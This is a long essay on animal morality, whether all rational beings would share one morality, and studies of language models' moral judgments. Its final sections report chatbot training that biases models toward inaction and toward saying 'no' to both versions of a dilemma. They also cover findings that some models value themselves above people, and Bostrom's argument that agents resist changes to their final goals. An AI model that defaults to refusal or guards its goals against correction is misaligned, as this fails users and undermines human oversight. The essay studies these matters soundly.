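Researchers take long looks as a sign that something was unexpected, but "expect" can mean either predict or require. A teacher may expect pupils to be late, because they usually are, and still expect them to be on time, because that is the rule. The chimpanzees' long looks could reflect either kind of expectation, or just interest in an infant in danger. A film of an infant falling out of a tree would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The chimpanzees also watched in groups, so one animal's interest may have attracted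 others.

The results don't meet Andrews's fourth condition. Scratching, yawning and restlessness were no more common during the infanticide film than during the others. One female made 88% of the 583 threats at the screen across all the films. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees notice breaches among strangers but get upset only about those in their own group.

Some reports from the wild support this, describing group members that screamed, protested and risked injury to defend a mother and her infant. But *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a male that snatched a six-day-old infant and began to eat it, and nobody intervened, although the party included three adult females besides the mother. One such case doesn't refute a norm, because people also fail to step in when it is dangerous. But it does mean that researchers need to count how often bystanders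 react and compare this with their reactions to other loud and violent events.

### Cucumbers and grapes

The most famous evidence that animals care about fairness is *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. Five female capuchin monkeys handed a pebble back to an experimenter in exchange for a slice of cucumber. They completed 95% of the exchanges when both monkeys in a pair got cucumber, but only 60% when the partner got a grape, according to *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes* (Talan, 2003). Some threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

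A monkey might refuse cucumber just because it has seen a grape, no matter who gets the grape. Brosnan and de Waal tested this by putting the grape in an empty cage, and the monkeys again refused cucumber more often. A monkey might also refuse because it is disappointed in the human, who could have given it something better.

Later studies had mixed results. Two studies, of seven and six capuchins, found no effect of inequality, but one of 13 capuchins found an effect. Brosnan's team found the effect in 20 chimpanzees but not in a later study of 24. One chimpanzee study found it only in males and another only in females, as you might expect if many of the positive results were due to chance.

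Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 studies of inequity aversion, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds of refusal were 29% higher when a partner did better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 72% higher. Showing the animals better food, whoever received it, raised the odds by 67%, a statistically significant effect. In the most informative comparison, which included only trials with better food on show, giving that food to a partner made no difference on average, with an interval from 32% lower odds to 41% higher.

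This is strong evidence against a large and widespread effect, but weaker evidence against an effect in capuchins alone. In the same comparison, capuchins' odds of refusal were 39% higher when a partner got the better food, but with only 30 monkeys the interval ran from 14% lower to more than double. The analysis also left out all dog studies, which measure refusal differently and have often found an effect. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) still holds that some nonhuman species respond badly when a partner gets more.

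Bonobos may have norms. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos and added data from an earlier experiment. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. In a second experiment, bonobos refused most when a machine gave a partner the better food, so disappointment in a human can't explain those refusals. But the researchers tested only three bonobos with the machine. The bonobos tested with a human didn't refuse more when a partner was present, and the researchers can't explain why.

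Even a clear result wouldn't establish a norm of fairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs* contrasts these tests with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. A person who refuses a low offer removes the inequality, whereas a capuchin that throws away its cucumber increases it, because its partner keeps the grape. The monkey is also protesting on its own behalf. If it had a norm of equal shares, we would expect it to object at least sometimes when it got the grape, or when two other monkeys received unequal rewards.

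### Can an animal act for a moral reason?

An animal might also do the right thing without following any rule. In a 2015 experiment, rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a pool of water. They learned faster if they had been in the water themselves, and when they could choose between freeing the companion and getting food, they usually freed the companion first.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that an animal like this can act for a moral reason. It is distressed by the other's distress, which is a bad thing, and its own distress moves it to help. It doesn't have to judge that suffering is bad or ask whether it should help. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject, as opposed to a moral agent, which can also deserve praise or blame. For example, a chimpanzee named Duane beat a female named Lola and threw her from a tree when she wouldn't follow him, and she died.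 On this view, Duane had bad motives but isn't to blame.

Christine Korsgaard, who develops Immanuel Kant's ethics, thinks morality requires more than kindness. A moral being must be able to step back from a motive and ask whether it is a good reason to act. An animal without this ability can't accept or reject its motives, so it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist one. Korsgaard thinks only humans have this ability. It is a separate question whether every being that has it must reach the same morality.

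Rowlands objects that reflection doesn't explain control. If I need to examine my anger to control it, I seem to need a further thought to control the examination, and so on. This shows that a second layer of thought isn't automatically under our control, but it may still be useful. A woman who notices that she is criticising a colleague out of envy can sometimes stop, and we have no evidence that a rat can do anything similar. Others object that Korsgaard's standard would exclude young children, and that we admire people who jump into a river to save someone without stopping to think. Korsgaard could reply that adult rescuers are able to reflect, even if they don't at the time.

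Experiments can test whether rats meet Rowlands's standard. Some researchers think that rats free a trapped companion only because they want company. In one study, rats stopped helping when they couldn't meet the companion afterwards, but in another they helped anyway. Another test would offer a rat two levers, one that frees the companion and one that blocks out its cries. A rat that only wanted relief from the noise would have no preference between them.

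But if rats passed every such test, Korsgaard and Rowlands could agree about everything the rats did, and Korsgaard could still call them kind but not moral while Rowlands called them both. Finding an animal that questions its own motives would matter more. Monkeys and dolphins seem to notice when they are unsure of an answer, but that is different from doubting whether they should want something. If a chimpanzee calmed down on discovering that another had hurt it by accident, it might have rejected its reason for anger, or the anger might just have faded. Observing creatures without language seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, because it is mainly about what counts as acting for a moral reason.

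### Profiles instead of amounts

In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers describe a species' empathy on five dimensions instead of asking whether the species has it. They score four or five abilities on each dimension as absent (0), weakly present (2) or strongly present (4), and take the average. Applying this rule to their scores for each ability produces the following profiles.

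| Dimension | Rats and mice | Dogs and wolves | Crows and jays | Great apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering another's feelings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Registering its situation | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Taking its perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexible behaviour | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

These profiles come close to a ranking. Great apes are first or joint first on every dimension, and rats and mice are last or joint last. Only the dog and crow families can't be ranked against each other without weighting the dimensions. This may be partly because the researchers derived the dimensions from a human example, a man who cooks a favourite meal for a lonely neighbour. They also gave each group the highest score that any of its species earned.

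Some of the scores are also doubtful. Dogs and wolves get 0 for the ability to treat others as members of a group with rules, because the researchers list no findings on it. But the biologist Marc Bekoff has long argued that dogs' play has rules, such as that a larger dog should hold back with a smaller one. Great apes get 4, based on one study and some papers about territory.

There is better evidence for several dimensions in people. Psychopaths can be very good at working out what others think and feel while caring little about it, so understanding can exist without much concern. Moral capacities can probably also exist separately. Rats help companions in distress, but nobody has shown that they are sensitive to group rules. Worker bees punish other workers for laying eggs when the colony has a queen, and we have no reason to think they do it out of sympathy. To find out whether these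 capacities vary together within a species, researchers would have to test the same animals on helping, conformity and reactions to harm, as they have done with learning and problem solving.

### Norms unlike ours

The bees' rule against workers laying eggs is the best candidate for a norm unlike ours, since no human society allows only one woman in thousands to have children. It fits the definition by Westra and colleagues because punishment helps keep the workers from laying. But the bees may simply be responding to cues such as smell. If so, their behavior differs from human norms mainly because it involves no thought about right and wrong. Sperm whales may also have a rule unfamiliar to us, softening their clicks near one another, though for the familiar purpose of protecting each other's hearing.

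There is better evidence that other animals have parts of human morality than that they have a different kind of morality. Rats act as if another's distress matters to them, and chimpanzees pay special attention to violence against infants. Neither has been shown to hold others to a standard when its own interests aren't involved. But researchers have mostly looked for human concerns, such as fairness and care. Even a recent attempt to use a philosophy from outside the West compared elephant families with *ubuntu*, an African ideal of human community.

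A search for unfamiliar norms could start from the animals' own reactions. Observers would record every act that makes uninvolved group members protest, or attack or avoid the animal that did it, including acts that seem harmless to us. Only then would they look for what those acts have in common.

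## Would every rational being reach the same morality?

Worker bees punish one another for laying eggs, probably without any thought of right and wrong. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin considered what would happen if creatures that lived this way could think as well as we do. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

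Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect was about as good as ours. He argued that attachment to the group is constant, while hunger or anger passes and leaves little memory. An animal that can look back on what it did will therefore be unhappy if it acted on a passing impulse against that attachment. If people lived like hive bees, whose workers kill their brothers, a woman who spared her brother out of tenderness might regret it for weeks, as we might regret a moment of cruelty. On this account, every intelligent social animal would have some sense of right and wrong, but what it thought right would depend on its instincts.

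The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way to keep the population down. Darwin answered that many human societies had limited their populations by killing baby girls. Frances Power Cobbe thought the example reversed the principles of social duty, and Darwin replied that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

That last reply makes the example less strange. Male bees gather no honey, and workers get rid of them when food runs short. If hive women killed their brothers only because everybody would otherwise starve, they might share our principles and be applying them in worse circumstances. To test whether reason leads everyone to one morality, we need a harder case, in which the stores are full, the brothers want to live, and the hive women know this but still think it their duty to kill them.

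### From acting for reasons to sparing a brother

Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, because it comes from reason rather than from feelings particular to humans. On his view, a hive woman's upbringing would explain what she believes, but she would have the same duties to other rational beings as we do.

Kant says to act only on a principle that you could will as a law for everybody. Making a false promise to get a loan fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises. Killing your brother in autumn doesn't undermine itself like this, since the hive could do it every year. A Kantian might ask whether a hive woman could still will this law if she imagined being a brother. She might answer that she could, and that she would die for the hive as some soldiers die for their country.

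Christine Korsgaard separates this test from a stricter one, which is to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. The brothers presumably wouldn't agree. But does reason require a hive woman to care whether they agree? Korsgaard tries to show that it does, starting from what it is to act for a reason. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. A reflective being can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
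2. She can't act until she has an answer, and to answer yes she needs a principle that she treats as a law for herself.
3. She gets her principles from descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, citizen or worker of the hive.
4. She needs some such description because she is a reflective being, who can't act without reasons. So if she values anything, she must also value herself as a reflective being.
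5. Other reflective beings, including her brother, have the same value, and their reasons count as reasons for her.
6. Whatever she commits herself to by acting at all is what she really ought to do.
7. So she ought not to kill her brother just because the hive expects it.

Korsgaard later restated the fourth step in *Valuing Our Humanity*. She says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves.

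Reflection alone could weaken the sense of duty in the hive. Korsgaard describes a lawyer who finds a late will that leaves a client's fortune to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer would hate herself for destroying it. But she has read David Hume, and believes she feels this way only because injustice usually does harm, which this time it wouldn't. With that in mind, she may stop disapproving. Similarly, a hive woman who read Darwin would learn that her sense of duty exists because killing brothers used to benefit the hive, and she can see from the full stores that it no longer does. She might stop believing in the duty, but that wouldn't give her a reason to care about her brother.

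Many critics deny step 5. A hive woman can accept that her brother's life matters to him as hers matters to her, and still see no reason to protect it. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone won't persuade the woman, and appeals instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language can be essentially private. Korsgaard concludes that reasons aren't private either, so other people can intrude on our thinking. Perhaps a brother who begged for his life would make his sister hesitate. But she could understand his reason without sharing it, as a goalkeeper understands why the striker wants to score. Step 5 is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and without it the argument doesn't protect the brother.

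### Why be an agent?

In 2006, David Enoch attacked step 6 instead. He argued that agency is like chess, whose rules bind you only if you have some reason to play. Even if nobody could count as an agent without valuing other reflective beings, this would matter only to someone who had a reason to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who does things very like actions but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency, and is happy that way. Similarly, a hive woman could concede to Korsgaard that the killing is not an action and still carry it out.

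Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency isn't like chess. You can decide whether to play chess from outside the game, but deciding whether to be an agent involves weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone who takes steps to lose consciousness chooses and carries out those steps as an agent. So a shmagent who argues with us is already acting as an agent, and one who doesn't argue poses no challenge. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also defends the idea that norms come from the nature of action, but argues that both sides misunderstand the source of those norms' authority.

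Ferrero's reply works against a hive woman who claims to be outside agency while she debates the matter. It is less clear that she must respect the rules of agency because she can't escape them, since a prisoner who can't leave may still ask whether the prison's rules deserve respect. Ferrero also doesn't try to derive any particular moral rule from what all agents share. Some critics think agents have too little in common to support a rule such as a ban on killing one's brother.

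### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith expects that all such people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts.

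So on Smith's view, the answer depends on what the hive women would want after all this thinking, not on what they want now. His evidence that people would agree is that moral arguments have sometimes ended in wide agreement, for instance about slavery. But those arguments took place among humans, who could usually feel some sympathy for the victims, so they provide little evidence about beings who start without sympathy for their brothers.

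Coherence doesn't guarantee agreement either. On the day of the 1996 American presidential election, *The New York Times* printed a crossword in which either CLINTON or BOB DOLE fitted the grid and all the crossing clues. Hive women and humans might also end up with two different sets of desires, each perfectly coherent. Smith could say that the hive women must still be making a mistake, but he would have to identify it.

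### Intelligence and goals

Hume thought that reason can discover facts and work out how to get what we want, but that only a desire can move us to act. If hive women killed their brothers because they wrongly believed the food stores were empty, reasoning could correct them. If they simply wanted their brothers dead, they might know every fact and go on wanting it without making any mistake. Hume did think that people share much of their morality because they share a capacity for sympathy, but that is a fact about human nature, and hive women might have a different nature.

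Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a related claim called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. A highly intelligent artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He expects intelligent aliens to be less strange than these artificial minds, since evolved creatures are likely to care about things like food, injury and their young. Hive women fiercely loyal to their community would fit that description.

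Bostrom and Kant could both be right, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is narrower than what Kant means by reason. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack the abilities needed to understand them. The hive women could therefore be very intelligent without being fully rational.

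Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by citing AIXI, the ideal agent that always picks the action with the best expected reward. If its environment rewarded the death of brothers, AIXI would plan their deaths as well as any agent could. This is good evidence that being able to plan doesn't make an agent kind, but weaker evidence about beings that reflect in Korsgaard's sense, because AIXI never evaluates whether its rewards are worth having. The thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't establish which goals intelligent beings usually have.

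### Street's dilemma

If there is a moral truth for all rational beings, we have to explain how humans came to know it when the hive women didn't. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists can't explain this. Realists believe that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks or wants, even after reflection.

Street starts by observing that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have more duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. Ancestors who thought the opposite would have left fewer descendants. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel they should kill other males' young. If we had evolved like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and value our own survival only as far as it was useful to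 others.

A realist can say that this influence had nothing to do with the moral truth. Street argues that we would then be like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. We might arrive by luck, but it isn't likely. The hive women ended up with different values, and we have no reason to think that luck brought us, rather than them, to the truth. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test our values only against our other values, which have the same history.

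The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who valued their children looked after them and so had more surviving descendants, and this explanation works whether or not children really are valuable. Beliefs about predators are different, because we can't explain why noticing a tiger was useful without mentioning the tiger. Street's account is simpler, and it also explains values that many of us now reject, such as favouring our own group over outsiders.

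Street concludes that realism is false, and that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. On one view of this kind, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has such a reason would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. A hive woman might then really have a reason to kill her brother. It wouldn't follow that we had a reason to let her, since our reasons would depend on our own values.

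### A truth that evolution didn't teach us

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, answer Street with an idea from Sidgwick. Natural selection may well explain why people think they should favour themselves and their families, and this should make us trust those judgments less. But it doesn't explain why anyone would believe that one individual's good matters no more than another's, because living by that principle would be a poor way to pass on one's genes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we know the principle through reason. The ability to reason was useful to our ancestors, but it also lets us grasp truths that were no use to them, much as it lets us do advanced mathematics.

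According to *La réponse naturelle* (Aubé Beaudoin, 2015), this means, in Street's terms, accepting that evolution and moral truth are unrelated. The reply avoids Street's sceptical conclusion by exempting a principle that evolution didn't produce. It also predicts that the women in the hive, if they reason well enough, will see that their brothers' good counts as much as anyone's, as Sidgwick expected of his superior bee.

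To support this, de Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions reached similar ideas. Roger Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, isn't convinced, because most of these traditions tie our duties to particular roles and relationships. He also notes that pure selfishness would pass the same test as pure impartiality, because evolution favours care for oneself and one's relatives, which doesn't explain the belief that a person has reason to care only about herself.

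*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) sets out a bigger problem. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. The belief that suffering is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive. If such an explanation is a reason to distrust our partiality towards family, it is also a reason to distrust this belief. A hive woman could therefore agree that her brother's good counts as much as hers, but believe that the best thing that can happen to a brother is to die for the hive.

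De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain why people believe each theory of what is good for them, no theory is at a disadvantage and we can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane's objection to this seems right. He compares it to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and who shouldn't just go back to their argument after discovering that they all believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them.

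Street herself suggests that being in pain partly consists of taking a sensation to be bad. If so, we and the hive women can agree that being killed painfully is bad for the brother in at least one way, because he takes the pain to be bad. But we would still need an argument that what is bad for him gives his sister a reason to stop.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, picks a normative claim and argues that realists can answer Street whether the claim is true or false. This may be enough to show that realism is consistent with evolution. It would be less help in an argument with the hive, because a philosopher there could try the same defence with a claim of her own.

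### Disagreement or a change of subject?

The hive women's verdicts and reasons differ from ours, and their moral concepts might too. When a hive woman calls it "right" to kill her brother, she may not mean what we mean by the word.

Philosophers often approach this question through Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the lakes are filled with a clear liquid that the inhabitants call "water" but that is a different compound from H₂O. When we say water is H₂O and they say it isn't, both statements are true, because the word refers to different liquids in the two places. Some moral realists think moral words work similarly and refer to whatever natural property governs how a community uses them.

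In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this idea with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and a different property governs their use of these words. Our use might depend on the consequences of actions, for example, and theirs on whether an action breaks certain rules. If "right" worked like "water", we and they could never contradict each other about what is right. Horgan and Timmons think we clearly could, so they conclude that moral words can't work like "water".

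Likewise, if "right" meant something different in the hive, the woman could truly say that killing her brother is right, we could truly say that it isn't, and we wouldn't be disagreeing. Street makes a similar point about two communities whose attitudes fix what each of them means by "good". They wouldn't be disagreeing either, and there would be no standard independent of both for judging whose sense of the word was better. For this reason she doesn't count such a view as realism.

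The main evidence from Moral Twin Earth is our strong impression that the two sides would disagree. But perhaps we are only noticing a conflict, since the hive woman is trying to kill her brother and we are trying to stop her. People can be in conflict without contradicting each other, as when two passengers want the last seat on a bus. So the story is good evidence that moral words do more than name a property, but it doesn't show that both sides are trying to describe the same truth.

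Matti Eklund makes the problem harder for realists in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose the hive has a word, "ought*", which settles what to do there just as "ought" does here, but is true of different actions. Each side uses its own word correctly. It seems natural to ask which word should guide us, but we get our own answer if we ask using our "should" and the hive's answer if we ask in its language. We seem to want to ask a further question, but neither language has a neutral word for it.

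Eklund asks whether reality itself could favour one way of acting over another. One way to defend the idea that it could is to suppose that a word's job fixes what it refers to, so that any two words that settle what to do must refer to the same thing. We and the hive women would then disagree after all, and at least one side would be wrong. Realists want this result, but they would have to explain why words with the same job can't refer to different things. The words for "water" on the two Earths have much the same job but refer to different substances.

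The hive women might also have no word that does that job. Korsgaard doubts that an intelligent species could be like this. She argues that alien scientists must have asked themselves what they ought to believe, and so would share our most basic concepts of right and good, even if they filled them in differently. This is plausible for any being that deliberates, and it fits Davidson's view that we can't make sense of a speaker without finding a good deal in common. But morality involves much more than an idea of what to do. A hive woman could have that idea without any idea of wronging somebody. She might think she owed every duty to the hive, so that failing to kill her brother would let the hive down and killing him would wrong nobody. She could learn what we mean by wronging somebody, as we can learn about a foreign custom, without coming to use the idea herself.

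### Reasoners that copy and merge

Human ideas of fairness depend on being able to count people. Bostrom points out that advanced software agents might make exact copies of themselves and swap memories and skills. He suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals.

Suppose a hive woman can copy herself, memories and all, and merge with her copies later. She and her brother have 12 jars of honey to share. If they divide it equally, each gets six. But if she first makes two copies of herself, four people share the honey and each gets three jars. When the three women merge again, she has nine jars and her brother has three. They could prevent this by giving each original person an equal share, so that the brother gets six jars and the three women get two each. That seems fair if the women will merge the same evening. But if they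 are going to live apart for twenty years, each woman gets a third of what the brother gets, although she is just as hungry as he is.

Other rules are similarly hard to apply. If the woman commits a murder and then splits in three, all three remember doing it, and it is unclear whether to punish one of them or all. If one of the three commits it after the split and they then merge, we can't punish the guilty one without punishing the innocent ones. If a copy dies an hour after the split and the others survive, an hour of memories may be all that is lost, so these women might have a strict rule against killing only when it would destroy the last copy, though a copy that wanted to go on living separately might object.

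Merging would also weaken a common objection to utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the greatest total well-being. Critics say it treats a society like a single person, although one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. But if three copies merge every night, the one that spent the day on the worst job shares in everything the others enjoyed. Crisp thinks concern for one's own good is harder to justify than concern for the good in general, because it depends on a doubtful idea of a self that lasts through time. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants would waste something good for no reason and another whose inhabitants don't care whose good it is, and he finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. The merged women would have some reason to live like the second group, at least among themselves, but their brother, who can't merge with them, would get nothing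 back if he gave up his life.

Copies could also develop a norm with no close human equivalent. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. For beings that can switch bodies, he suggests, keeping the same goals might be a large part of what survival means. If one copy of the hive woman began to think her brother should live, the others might see the change much as we see a fatal illness, and feel obliged to restore her from an earlier copy.

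## Do AI systems reason about moral questions as people do?

A language model's answer to a moral question, such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five, depends in large part on the text it learned to predict, in which people constantly praise, blame and excuse one another. Developers then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. They usually aim for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which can conflict, as *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) points out. Some developers also use written principles. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

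The material AI models are trained on all comes from people, so we should expect models to judge moral questions much as people do. A model's judgment that lying is usually wrong is hardly evidence for Kant's view that reason leads every rational being to the same morality, because the model could have learned that judgment from us. Differences between models and people are more informative, since copying alone can't explain them.

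Some models even show the same inconsistencies as people. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5 were also affected by whether the harm was personal, as it is when someone is pushed.

### Saying no to both questions

Language models often contradict themselves by answering no to opposite versions of the same moral question, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. For example, a model might answer no when asked whether it would leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and no again when asked whether it would stay on the call rather than help.

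*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, they gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They were also more altruistic in nine further problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

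People also tend to judge harm they cause more harshly than equal harm they allow, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. But people did not share the models' general tendency to answer "no". When the researchers reworded the dilemmas and tested another 474 people, their answers stayed fairly stable while the models' answers shifted. The same happened with everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

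The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, another had further training as a chatbot, and the third had further training on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases, so they seem to come from chatbot training and not from human text. One possible reason is that people rating the answers may favour caution, because advice to act can look harmful if things go badly, while advice to leave things alone seldom does. The experiment covered only one family of models, and other developers may train theirs differently.

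### The deer in the road

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. In the first question, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for you to ask her to, and in the second, she is about to do it unless you stop her.

| Ask your friend to kill the deer? | Stop your friend from killing it? | What the answers have in common |
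|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer should die |
| No | Yes | The deer should live |
| No | No | You should do nothing |
| Yes | Yes | You should step in |

A model that tossed a coin for each answer would say "no" to both questions in 25% of pairs. The eight main models did so in 30% on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma. Gemini's low figure is partly misleading, because the model said "yes" to both in another 23%. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, said "no" to both in 6 to 25% of pairs. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of these five, although it was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues had found a strong preference for inaction. Results for one model can therefore depend heavily on which dilemmas researchers choose.

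Lee and colleagues chose hard cases by having a model answer as five kinds of philosopher, including a utilitarian and a follower of Kant, and keeping only the scenarios on which the five disagreed. On the scenarios they left out, the eight models said "no" to both questions only 12% of the time. The models seem to default to doing nothing mostly when each side has good arguments, as people often do.

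When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their average fell from 30% to 14%, although the share of double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. But when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, the average rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, its later reasoning may only justify the choice. Many psychologists think people's moral reasoning often works this way too.

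The study has no human participants, so it can't establish whether models are worse than people. Its design is also flawed because doing nothing is always the "no" answer, so a model biased toward answering "no" would get the same score as one biased against acting.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and collected about 1.35 million answers. To separate some of the influences on those answers, Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B.

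Without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on average 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an option when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". About 70 of those points were due to the word and 21 to the order of the answers. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap by 70 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such gap, but with words and order balanced, it was 42 points more likely to endorse an option by affirming a statement than by rejecting one. Reasoning reduced this to 22 points. Survey researchers have long known of a milder form of this tendency to agree in people, some of whom will agree with a statement and later with its opposite.

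Not all models tend to say "no", and some new ones lean towards agreeing. The form of the question mattered most when a model was close to undecided. When the models wrote their decisions in their own words, they took a clear side 97.5% of the time, and those decisions closely matched their ratings on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). Most of these models therefore appear to have fairly stable verdicts that a yes-or-no question can distort. The dilemmas were well known, though, and a model's verdicts might be less stable on dilemmas that weren't in its training data.

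### Do the choices add up to values?

If a model has values, its choices should be consistent across very different topics. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in 23 models with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, in both orders. They then looked for utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices:

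P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

No set of utilities can fit a model's choices well if it often prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Pairwise choices among three outcomes can form eight patterns, two of which are circular, so random choices would be circular 25% of the time. The largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time, and consistency generally increased with model size.

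Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems of their own. But you would also expect consistent choices from a model that predicts what a typical person would choose, since most people would agree about many of these pairs of outcomes. The method also can't record that two outcomes are incomparable, because the model must answer "A" or "B". If the model picks "A" in both orders, the method counts it as indifferent, though the model may just be biased toward that letter.

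The content of the values is more surprising than their consistency. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and some models valued themselves above people. Few people would defend either view. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries change with the deployment setting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices about whom a driverless car should spare changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If an exchange rate between lives depends on things like the setting or the labels, it is hard to call it a value.

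Values should also affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which models did four kinds of writing task after being told that success would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake, and the work was no better when the outcome was ranked high. Direct instructions about effort did change the quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could vary their effort. We would doubt that a person wanted something if she never tried harder to get it, but the models may not have believed that good writing would, say, reduce poverty.

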